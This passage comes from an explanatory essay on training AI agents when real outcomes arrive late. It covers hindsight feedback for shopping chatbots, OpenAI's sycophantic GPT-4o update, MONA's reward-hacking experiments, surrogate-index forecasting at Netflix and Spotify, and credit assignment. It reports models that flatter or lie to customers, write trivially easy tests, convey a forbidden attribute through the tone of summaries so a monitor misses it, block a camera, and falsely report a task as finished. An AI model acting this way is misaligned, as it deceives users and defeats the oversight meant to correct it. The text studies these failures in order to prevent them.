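| Online | Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Online | Hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
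| Offline | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | Hindsight, large simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed and still gave nearly the highest possible rating. The weaker simulator still produced a positive utility, as expected from the argument about errors.

With immediate feedback, the online training method did more damage than the offline one. The offline method learns from a fixed set of compared replies, while the online method keeps generating new replies and adjusting the model to their predicted ratings, much as a self-improvement loop does.

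Training on immediate shopping ratings also hurt performance outside shopping. On a test of spotting made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 57% to 50% after this training, but was 58% after training on ratings given in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten of these shopping scenarios. The average immediate ratings were almost the same, 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. After the participants found out what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The first chatbot also had lower true utility (−0.16 versus 0.43) and a higher regret rate (64% versus 23%), based on whether buyers would return the product.

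This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice. It is weaker evidence about real shops, because the participants spent no money of their own and chose from prepared questions and answers. A language model supplied all the training feedback. Its choices matched the majority view of thirty people in each of ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the check was small.

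A chatbot can also learn to exploit partial hindsight, because customers learn only the features of the product they bought. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied on learning that it had adjustable racks, without finding out that the $770 one had them too. The purchase had a utility of 0.81 because the dishwasher met the requirement, but the customer had overpaid by $180.

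For the marketing agent, hindsight simulation protects buyers better than it predicts revenue. The owner wants to know whether a reader will buy, which depends on what the post says, so the simulator needs the post as input. A persuasive falsehood in the post might then mislead the simulator as it does readers. But the agent could leave the post out when it simulates what happens after a purchase, such as whether the product does what the buyer needs.

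### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

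The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.20 above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the comparison 0.08 towards flattery. Any one of them leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.12, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

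OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. In the human study of shopping chatbots, people who had just received bad advice rated it as highly as good advice, which may explain why such a trial can mislead.

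In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That fits the argument about forecasts, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

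OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even if user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. With these changes, OpenAI consults more people or asks better questions, but still before the consequences of the advice are known. These checks could still have caught this update, since OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, long before anyone could have measured its effect on users' lives.

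### When the outcome is a person's life

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem is hardest where people most need good advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a failing relationship may learn only months later whether the advice helped. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, one of working out which earlier action caused a result. As the wait grows, feedback becomes sparser and noisier, and training drifts towards the most plentiful signal, which in practice is approval of the latest reply.

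One proposal is for companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. They would measure delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals, and judge whole series of conversations rather than single replies. Users could choose whether the assistant simply does what they ask, thinks with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

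The paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test such a mode. Credit assignment is also only part of the difficulty. Anderson and colleagues note that companies rarely observe whether a conversation changed anything later, so they often have no result to assign credit for. A follow-up survey would provide one, and the researchers suggest using established psychological questionnaires. But survey answers are judgements too, and users can correct an earlier rating only if they find out what the advice did. A user whom the assistant has persuaded to blame everyone else for a broken friendship may report no regret.

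### The agent's own verdict

The fastest feedback comes from the agent itself, which can declare a task finished before anyone else has looked at it. Each night, the marketing agent could judge which of its posts were persuasive and write the lesson into its instructions.

In *EVO-HARNESS*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent learns from this kind of verdict. Their agent keeps its model fixed and improves by rewriting its skills, which are short written guides for later tasks. After a failed task, it proposes a lesson, and an editing step adds the lesson, merges it with existing guidance or discards it. Wei and colleagues varied only the feedback. In one version, the model judged for itself whether it had succeeded and what to learn. In another, it received only a pass or fail from outside, and in a third, it also received details such as error messages.

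| Feedback | Mixed reasoning tasks (1,899) | Software repairs (300) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.54% | 63.67% |
| The model's own verdict | 27.96% | 61.67% |
| Pass or fail | 29.86% | 67.33% |
| Pass or fail with details | 34.02% | 67.00% |

The agent that learned from its own verdicts did worse on both sets than an agent that learned nothing. The drops are small, about 30 of the 1,899 reasoning tasks and six of the 300 repairs, and could be chance. On the reasoning tasks, the agent solved 115 more tasks with detailed outside feedback than with its own verdicts. That gap is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that outside feedback is better for the reasoning tasks, but only weak evidence that self-judgement does harm.

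In one of the web tasks, the agent had to create one email label and disable another. It reported doing both, but a program that checked the mailbox found the second label still on. An agent that believes its own false report of success won't reflect on what went wrong. If it instead mistakes a success for a failure, it may write a rule against something that worked.

The outside feedback helped because it contained information that the agent's own opinion didn't. It came from software tests for the repairs and, for the reasoning tasks, from a judge who scored answers against a list of criteria. This feedback was also quick, so speed wasn't the problem with self-judgement. The memory system by Tang and colleagues, described earlier, uses self-judgement more safely, since the agent's reflections only divide up a final score that comes from outside.

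### The case for judging before the outcome

Unlike the argument so far, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) opposes waiting for consequences, real or simulated, in one important class of cases. An agent that learns from outcomes can discover a strategy that scores well for reasons nobody understands, and people may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or harmful. Developers can correct such behaviour only if they notice it. Today they usually do, and they change the reward, as Cursor did when Composer started avoiding risky edits.

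Farquhar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, concentrate on reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action earns its reward by setting up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows this because it chooses action $a_i$ at step $i$ to maximise

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

which includes all the later rewards. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, maximises only

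$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Suppose that on Monday the marketing agent can publish either a demonstration or a vague post hinting at trouble with a rival's product. The owner doesn't know that the hint is false. They give the demonstration an approval of 3 and the hint 1, because they can't see what the hint is for. On Tuesday the agent publishes an offer, which earns 5 after the demonstration and 20 after the hint, because the hint has worried people. With no discounting, ordinary training adds the scores from both days, getting 3 + 5 = 8 for the demonstration and 1 + 20 = 21 for the hint, so it teaches the agent to spread rumours. MONA trains Monday's choice only on Monday's approval, so it teaches the agent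 to publish demonstrations. This works even if the owner never finds out that the hint was false, as long as they rate it below the demonstration.

The same calculation would rule out an honest Monday post that worked for reasons the owner couldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and that would have been hard to learn with MONA. The drawback is more serious in Go, where the score is exactly right, than in tasks where the score might be wrong.

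### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial environments. Two of them used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected how the model learned the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a proper set of hidden tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code.

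In the loan task, the model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described an English teacher with identical figures as having "very little disposable income". The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect them.

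The remaining environment was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, so an agent could obstruct the camera's view and score twice. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to do this, but a MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval noisier, the agent had to optimise further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good results without cheating.

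The researchers deliberately built faults into these environments, and they had to tell the programming model that it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The results show that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such strategies. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought better monitoring could handle.

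### Where the two positions conflict

MONA requires that approval not depend on outcomes. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They reply to Liang and colleagues that it would be safer to keep judging actions before their outcomes are known and to address sycophancy by other means.

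MONA does not protect against a single reply that flatters the overseer or lies convincingly, so developers need other methods for those cases. The MONA paper's proof shows that a MONA agent loses the incentive to control later states and rewards but keeps the incentive to influence the approval it receives now. The shopping chatbot's lie about 8K takes one reply, so a MONA overseer who believed the lie would reward it.

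The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two papers study different weaknesses. Liang's chatbots could change what the customer believed about a television but not the television itself. In such a case, the outcome is a reliable check on the customer's opinion. Farquhar's programming agent wrote the tests that would measure it, and the grid agent could cover the camera, so the agents could manipulate the outcome measure. The loan decisions were accurate, but the designers also wanted nationality to play no part in them, and the measure of success left that out.

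An overseer's approval doesn't have to be fast. Farquhar and colleagues would allow it to come from a prediction market or an entire research project, as long as it doesn't use what the agent's action caused. Likes and the hearts in Meta's experiment also come before the outcome, but they record a reader's reaction, not an overseer's prediction of what the post will do.

In practice, it is hard to keep outcomes from influencing approval. If the marketing agent's owner looks at the sales figures each month and adjusts what they approve of, their approval starts to carry some information about outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up this question, which Farquhar and colleagues left open. As approval depends more on achieved outcomes, MONA's guarantees may weaken, until in the extreme case it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

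### Does a closer outcome help?

For the marketing agent, sales are closer to the goal than likes and harder to fake than a test the agent wrote itself. But sales records, like the loan records, can omit how the agent got the result. El and Zou also trained the two models from their social-media experiment to write sales pitches and campaign messages, using the same method. Another model then checked the texts against the original product descriptions and biographies.

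| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |

"Misleading" here means misrepresenting the product in a sales pitch or including disinformation in a campaign message. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Misleading texts became more common even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

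El and Zou emphasise relative increases, but the absolute increases in sales are small. They tested 1,024 products, so Llama produced about three more misleading pitches and Qwen about four, which could easily be chance. The election figures correspond to roughly 14 and 16 more misleading messages. The direction is fairly consistent across all the tasks, which makes the pattern believable, but the size of any one sales result is unreliable. Qwen also became slightly more misleading in sales while winning hardly any more often, so the false claims weren't simply a side effect of selling more.

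More importantly, the simulated customers behind these "sales" picked the more attractive pitch and never received the product. In Liang's terms, a sale is a decision based on a forecast, so it can be influenced in the same way as a rating. Revenue is the marketing agent's slow outcome, but the buyer pays the $100 before experiencing the consequences. Refunds, renewals and complaints come afterward, and would expose the made-up claim about silicone.

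They wouldn't catch everything. A voter may never learn that a campaign message was false, and a false post can harm people who bought nothing. El and Zou point out that such harms usually fall on the public rather than the company.

### What each kind of feedback is good for

How much an agent can trust a judgement depends on what the judge could know when making it and whether the agent could influence it.

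| Feedback | Can be trusted for | Can't be trusted for |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's immediate reaction | Whether a post is clear, funny or annoying | Consequences the reader has to guess |
| The agent's own verdict | Suggesting what someone else should check | Deciding whether a task succeeded |
| An outside test | The conditions it covers | Anything it leaves out, or tests the agent wrote |
| An overseer's approval in advance | Blocking plans whose purpose nobody can see | Spotting a convincing lie or an unfamiliar good idea |
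| A sale | Whether people will pay | Whether the product was what they expected |
| A refund or a rating after use | Whether the product kept its promise | Better options the buyer never heard of, or harm to others |

The marketing agent's owner can use approval as a veto and sales as the score. The owner rejects posts that make false claims or whose purpose they can't work out, and the agent compares the remaining styles by sales. If the owner added approval to the score instead, a large enough gain in sales could outweigh a lie. With a veto, an agent that learns which posts get through may still learn to disguise ones the owner would otherwise reject, as the loan model did with its summaries. A veto also doesn't speed up the comparison between two honest styles.

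## Forecasting the slow outcome from early evidence

Comparing two honest styles by sales takes 390 posts of each. The agent can compare them much sooner if its reward is a forecast of each post's sales, based on the evidence so far and corrected as the actual results come in.

Suppose every sale starts with a free trial. Provocative posts bring in five trial sign-ups per 100 posts, demonstrations bring in 15, and one trial in five becomes a sale. That gives the same one and three sales per 100 posts as before. A trial is worth 0.2 × $100 = $20, so the forecast is $1 for an average provocative post and $3 for an average demonstration. If each post produces either one trial or none, the difference in trials equals two standard errors when

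$$0.10 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85}{n}}, \qquad n = 70.$$

Publishing 70 posts of each style takes 14 days, and the last sign-ups arrive two days later. Comparing the styles by sales takes up to 108 days. Likes would separate the styles after five posts of each, but would rank the wrong style first.

The forecast for each trial changes as the trial gets older. If purchases come ten days after sign-up on average, with the exponential delays of Chapelle's model, a trial that has not led to a purchase after $d$ days still has a chance of

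$$\frac{0.2\exp(-d/10)}{0.8 + 0.2\exp(-d/10)}$$

of doing so. That is 8.4% after ten days and 1.2% after thirty. The trial's forecast value therefore starts at $20 and either falls to $8.40 and then $1.20, or jumps to $100 when the user pays. If the rates are right, these changes cancel out on average, so the agent can fairly compare new posts with old ones.

### The giveaway

Now the agent tries a giveaway, in which everyone who starts a trial can win a prize. It brings in 30 trials per 100 posts, but only 1% of those users buy. At $20 per trial, the forecast is $6 per post, twice the figure for demonstrations, but the true value is $0.30. An agent that learns from the forecast will switch to giveaways and earn $2.70 less per post than from demonstrations. It is also quite likely to find a tactic like this, because it gets the same $20 reward for every trial.

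When the agent changes its behaviour, it has to relearn the forecast separately for the new behaviour. If it keeps a single conversion rate for all trials, that rate will fall as giveaway users fail to buy, but the agent will still favour giveaways because they bring in twice as many trials as demonstrations. With a separate rate for giveaways, it can find the mistake fairly quickly. Ten giveaway posts a day bring in three trials a day. After twelve days, a conversion rate of one in five would have produced about three sales, with only a 5% chance of none. At the true rate, the chance of none is 86%. By then the agent has lost about $320.

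So why not keep a separate rate for every style? The forecast would then be

$$\frac{\text{trials}}{\text{posts}} \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{trials}} = \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{posts}},$$

which is just the sales record, and the agent would need about 390 posts of each style again. The saving comes from assuming that trials from different styles convert at similar rates. The assumption can be rough, since demonstrations stay ahead unless a provocative trial is more than three times as likely to lead to a sale. But the agent has to get it from somewhere other than the two styles it is comparing.

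### The surrogate index

Economists who study job training programmes want to know the effect on lifetime earnings, which takes decades to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes, such as early earnings and employment, into one forecast of the long-term outcome. They use two sets of data. An archive contains the early outcomes $S$, the long-term outcome $Y$ and any background facts $X$ for each case. The new experiment contains $S$, $X$ and the action $A$, but not yet $Y$. The index is the forecast learned from the archive,

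$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x,\, \text{archive}],$$

and the average long-term outcome of action $a$ in the experiment is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(S, X) \mid A = a,\, X]\,\big].$$

The researcher forecasts $Y$ for every case that received action $a$, then averages the forecasts over the background facts. With no background facts, the marketing agent's index is $20 for a post with a trial and zero for a post without one. With 15 trials in 100 demonstrations, the average is $3 per post.

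*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this result. First, the choice of action in the experiment must be as good as random once $X$ is known. Second, Prentice's condition must hold, meaning that the action carries no further information about $Y$ once $S$ and $X$ are known. Third, the average $Y$ for a given $S$ and $X$ must be the same in the archive as in the experiment. Giveaways violate Prentice's condition because a giveaway trial is worth less than a demonstration trial. If the owner has doubled the price since the archive was made, the third assumption fails even for demonstrations.

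Combining several early outcomes can make Prentice's condition more plausible. Suppose one trial user in three opens the product again the next day. Half of those users buy, compared with one in twenty of the rest, so one in five trial users buys overall. If nobody who came for the prize opens the product again, the index values a giveaway trial at 5% of $100 instead of 20%. The forecast for giveaways drops from six sales per 100 posts to 1.5. That is still five times the true figure but below the three for demonstrations, so the agent now ranks the styles correctly.

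The giveaway also shows, less obviously, that a forecast based on trials can be too high even when all of the giveaway's effect on sales goes through trials. Most people in the archive who started a trial already wanted the product, which is partly why they bought it, but a prize leads people to start trials without wanting to buy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that an index overestimates long-term effects when something unobserved raises both the early outcomes and the late one. Adding more early outcomes helps only if they reveal the unobserved cause, as opening the product again does here by showing who wants it.

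For this reason, the platform experts at the workshop Sigerson and colleagues describe prefer to learn an index from past experiments rather than from ordinary user records. They note that in a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong. But learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components, and many companies have too few.

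### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts against long-run results at Netflix. The 200 tests compared 1,098 changes to personalisation algorithms with the existing versions. For each change, the researchers forecast an outcome's daily average over 63 days from its first 14 days, then compared the forecast effect with the measured one.

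The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the 63-day measurement found no significant effect for about 79% of the changes, and predicting "no effect" every time would have matched it on all of those. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of the changes. By those figures, the methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of the changes, so the reported agreement looks slightly too high.

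The results for successful changes are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% were significantly better at 63 days and none were significantly worse. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes that were significantly better. Noise in the 63-day measurements may also explain some of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed successes (1/0.65 is 1.54), while the shorter tests could free enough capacity for up to 300% more.

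This is good evidence for forecasting a long average from its own first two weeks. Those weeks are also part of the average, which makes the task easier than forecasting sales from trials. Sigerson and colleagues report that an early version of the target outcome is often hard to beat as a forecast, but can work poorly when the target is a rare, one-off event such as a travel booking. A $100 purchase is much more like a booking than like daily Netflix use.

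*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tests a case closer to the agent's, in which a company used the index to train a policy. The paper reports that after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy, so early revenue was more useful as an input to a forecast than as a target. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the policy trained on the index and one trained on the true outcome had little statistical power.

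### Learning through proxies

The surrogate index starts from a finished archive, but a self-improving agent has to learn the forecast while using it. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) studied an early version of this problem in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*. Their example is a shop that wants to recommend ebooks customers will finish within 90 days. New books arrive every day, so the shop can't wait 90 days to learn about each one, but after a day it knows how far a customer has read.

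They split the prediction into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z h(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid z).$$

$x$ is the book, $z$ is the proxy (how far the customer has read) and $y$ is whether the customer finishes. The shop can learn $h$ within a day, separately for each book. Each result for $g$ takes 90 days, but $g$ is the same for all books. For the marketing agent, $h$ is the chance that a post in a given style leads to a trial, and $g$ is the chance that a trial leads to a sale.

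Regret here measures the quality of predictions, not lost sales. On each round, the forecaster's loss is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened, and regret is its total loss minus that of the best possible forecaster. With $N$ items and a delay of $D$ rounds, the factored method's regret is at most on the order of $D + N$. A direct method, which learns about each item only from its final outcomes, has regret of at least about $D \times N$ in the worst case. Both bounds leave out logarithms and the numbers of possible proxies and outcomes. With twenty styles and a delay of 300 posts, $D + N$ is 320 and $D \times N$ is 6,000.

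The product arises because the direct method may have to wait again for every new item. If the agent introduces a style and makes 300 posts in it before the first outcome is due, it makes 300 predictions without having seen any outcome for that style, and it does the same for the next nineteen styles. The factored method has to wait for $g$ only once. This advantage depends on the order of the items. If the agent drew styles at random from a fixed mix, the direct method's regret would also grow like $D + N$.

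In one experiment, Mann and colleagues predicted whether a software project on GitHub would have at least three commits in the next three weeks, using the number of commits in the first week as the proxy. Partway through, they switched the test from quiet projects to busy ones. The factored forecasters recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one.

The link between proxy and outcome also differed between quiet and busy projects, so the simple factored forecaster never became as accurate as a version with a correction:

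$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z \big(1 + \delta(y \mid x, z)\big)\, h(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid z).$$

The correction $\delta$ starts near zero and lets an item depart from the common rate once its outcomes come in. For giveaways, the estimated chance of a sale after a trial has to fall from 20% to 1%, so $1 + \delta$ has to reach 0.05. In a second experiment, on engagement with items from an online marketplace, both factored versions beat the direct method when new items kept arriving. When the items stayed much the same, the corrected version did about as well as the direct method, and the simple version did worse. The correction is a sensible default, but it can't help with giveaways until some giveaway trials have had time to become sales.

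Mann and colleagues' forecaster also doesn't choose what to recommend. An agent that does needs an estimate of how uncertain each forecast is, or it may drop a style after a few posts do badly by chance.

### A belief about the whole trace

*Impatient Bandits* combines a forecast with this kind of uncertainty. It addresses a problem at Spotify, which wants to recommend new podcasts that listeners will keep returning to. In the 2023 version, the outcome is the number of days on which a listener plays a show during the 59 days after discovering it. Each listener's record is a sequence of 59 ones and zeros, which Spotify sees one day at a time.

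The method begins with a belief about what a new show's average trace $\bar z$ will look like. This belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The method treats each listener's trace as a noisy copy of the average,

$$z_m = \bar z + \varepsilon_m,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_m$ is also normal, with mean zero and covariance matrix $V$.

The researchers estimate all three parameters from past shows with complete records. The average trace is $\mu$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how shows differ from one another, including how strongly a good first week correlates with a good second month. The matrix $V$ describes how listeners to the same show differ.

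When the first $\ell$ days of a trace are in, the belief becomes

$$\mu' = \mu + K(z_{:\ell} - \mu_{:\ell}), \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - K\,\Sigma_{:\ell,:}, \qquad K = \Sigma_{:,:\ell}\,(\Sigma_{:\ell,:\ell} + V_{:\ell,:\ell})^{-1}.$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what listeners did and what the model predicted. $K$ converts that difference into a change in the forecast for all 59 days, including those still to come. $K$ is large when early days predict later ones well and small when individual listeners' behavior is very noisy. The model repeats the update for every trace and uses new days as they arrive. Adding up the entries of $\mu'$ gives the forecast for the show, and $\Sigma'$ gives its uncertainty. Thompson sampling uses both to choose which show to recommend.

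The marketing agent could use the same method with a trace of only two entries, trials and sales per 100 posts. Suppose past styles averaged ten trials with a standard deviation of 5 and two sales with a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between the two was 0.8. After 70 posts of each style, the noise in the trial rate has a variance of about 12.9. If trials have come in at their true averages and no sales results are in yet, the forecast for demonstrations is

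$$2 + \frac{0.8 \times 5 \times 1}{5^2 + 12.9}\,(15 - 10) = 2.5$$

sales per 100 posts, and by the same formula it is 1.5 for provocative posts. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.76. Thompson sampling would therefore choose demonstrations for about 84% of the next posts, whereas on likes it would have chosen them for 2%. It would keep making some provocative posts, because their trials might turn out to convert unusually well. However many posts the agent makes, trials alone can't raise the share of demonstrations above 97%. Only sales can settle the rest.

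The extended 2025 version of *Impatient Bandits* proves a bound on regret that shows how much early evidence can help. It is the bound for a learner that waits for complete outcomes, multiplied by $e^{-\text{VoPF}}$. VoPF, the value of progressive feedback, measures how much the early evidence reveals about an option's average outcome beyond what the finished outcomes already reveal. In this model, if early evidence halves the standard deviation of the learner's belief about that average, it also halves the bound. If early evidence is useless, the factor is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

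### Four learners at Spotify

The researchers tested the method in simulations built from real listening records. They learned the parameters from 200 shows published in late 2021, then had four learners choose among 200 shows from early 2022 for 180 simulated days. All four used Thompson sampling and differed only in the feedback they received.

| Learner | Feedback it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
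| Progressive | Each day of listening as it arrives | Close to the oracle |
| Delayed | The complete trace, after 60 days | Poor for 60 days, then much better |
| Day-two proxy | Whether the listener came back the next day | Good for about a month, then stops improving |
| Oracle | The complete trace, immediately | Best, but impossible in practice |

With enough listeners, eight days of listening data explained half of the variation in total listening between shows, and a month explained 95%.

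The delayed learner recovers because it learns from the slow outcome itself. After day 60, complete traces arrive every day, and its estimates move towards the true averages. The proxy learner's estimates move towards the share of listeners who return on day two, so more data makes them more precise without correcting the ranking. The proxy learner soon recommends a small set of shows almost exclusively, while the progressive learner explores for longer.

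Suppose 40% of listeners return to show A the next day, 35% to show B and 10% to show C, but over two months they play A on four days, B on five and C on one. The proxy learner correctly rejects C but settles on A, so it loses one day of listening per recommendation, compared with recommending B, for as long as it runs. A delayed learner recommends all three equally for 60 days, losing an average of 1.67 days per recommendation, and then switches to B. At one recommendation a day, the delayed learner's total loss stops at 100 days of listening, and the proxy learner's loss exceeds that after day 100.

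This recovery requires the options to last long enough. In another simulation, the learners had 60 shows to choose from, and a new one replaced the oldest each day. Each show was available for only 60 days, so the delayed learner got its first complete results for a show just as that show was leaving. It did no better than the proxy learner, and the progressive learner had less than half the regret of either. A marketing agent that invents new styles every month would have the same problem.

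The progressive learner also depends heavily on past shows. When the researchers replaced the learned parameters with uninformative ones, it did only about as well as the delayed learner.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that a listener would try a show multiplied by the number of days they would then listen, but only the new version used incomplete traces to estimate the number of days. Among recently released shows, the new version raised listening days per displayed recommendation by over 50%. This gain was large partly because the old version gave all new shows the same default estimate. Across the whole shelf of recommendations, the gain was 7%, and slightly fewer listeners tried a new show. Neither version explored on purpose, so the test provides strong evidence for the forecast but little evidence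 about the bandit algorithm.

### Where forecasts stay wrong

An agent can't forecast the slow outcome without some completed outcomes. By the time the marketing agent has made 70 posts of each style, it has about 14 trials, of which about three will become sales. Even after all three sales are recorded, its estimate of the conversion rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The agent can still rank the styles if it assumes that both convert trials to sales at the same rate, but it can't tell whether either style earns enough to cover its costs. Records from similar products would help, as data from past podcasts did at Spotify.

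Tracking uncertainty doesn't protect the agent from unfamiliar behaviour either. In the two-entry model, 30 trials per 100 giveaway posts eventually lead to a forecast of 5.2 sales with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true figure is 0.3, about eight standard deviations away. The model's uncertainty is based on how much past styles differed, and none of them offered prizes. Because the standard deviation is so small, the model would need complete sales records for roughly 350 giveaway posts before its forecast for them fell below the 2.8 it gives for demonstrations. A separate check that compares predicted with actual sales for each style could flag the error in about twelve days.

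Sigerson and colleagues describe the same risk at large platforms. An index learned from experiments with notifications can be very misleading when applied to changes in ranking, and it can go out of date as the notifications change. One participant gave an example of gaming in which engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team could raise day 7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would break the link between the two. The confidence intervals wouldn't show this, because they are calculated as if the link still held.

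Forecasts that are too high are easier to correct than forecasts that are too low. An agent that overrates giveaways will make many of them and eventually see that they don't lead to sales. But suppose detailed technical posts bring in only four trials per 100 posts, and nine in ten trial users buy. The forecast is 0.8 sales per 100 posts, but the actual rate is 3.6, which is better than demonstrations. If the agent drops the style because of the forecast, it won't see the sales that would show the forecast was wrong. Company archives also have fewer long-run records for checking forecasts of harm, because teams usually stop experiments with obviously bad early results.

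Every correction also requires the agent to know which post and which trial led to a sale. If the agent can't trace a sale to its trial, it counts that trial as a failure and learns a conversion rate that is too low.

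## Tying a late result to the action that caused it

On day 30, someone pays $100 because of a demonstration that the marketing agent published on day 0. In between, the agent has published 300 more posts and revised its strategy 30 times. If it credits the sale to its current strategy, it may reinforce a style that had nothing to do with the purchase.

### Credit that fades with time

The usual rule in reinforcement learning gives the most credit to the most recent actions. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, analyse why this works. Temporal-difference methods keep an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come from each situation, or state. After each step they compute a surprise,

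$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward, $S_t$ is the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Each state also has an eligibility trace, a number that rises by one whenever the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The method then adjusts every state's value in proportion to the surprise times the trace, so whatever happened $d$ steps ago gets credit in proportion to $(\gamma\lambda)^d$.

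If each post is one step, the choice of decay has these effects:

| Decay per post | Credit left after 100 posts | Credit left after 300 posts | Share of all credit that goes to the latest ten posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | practically none | 65% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 74% | 1% |

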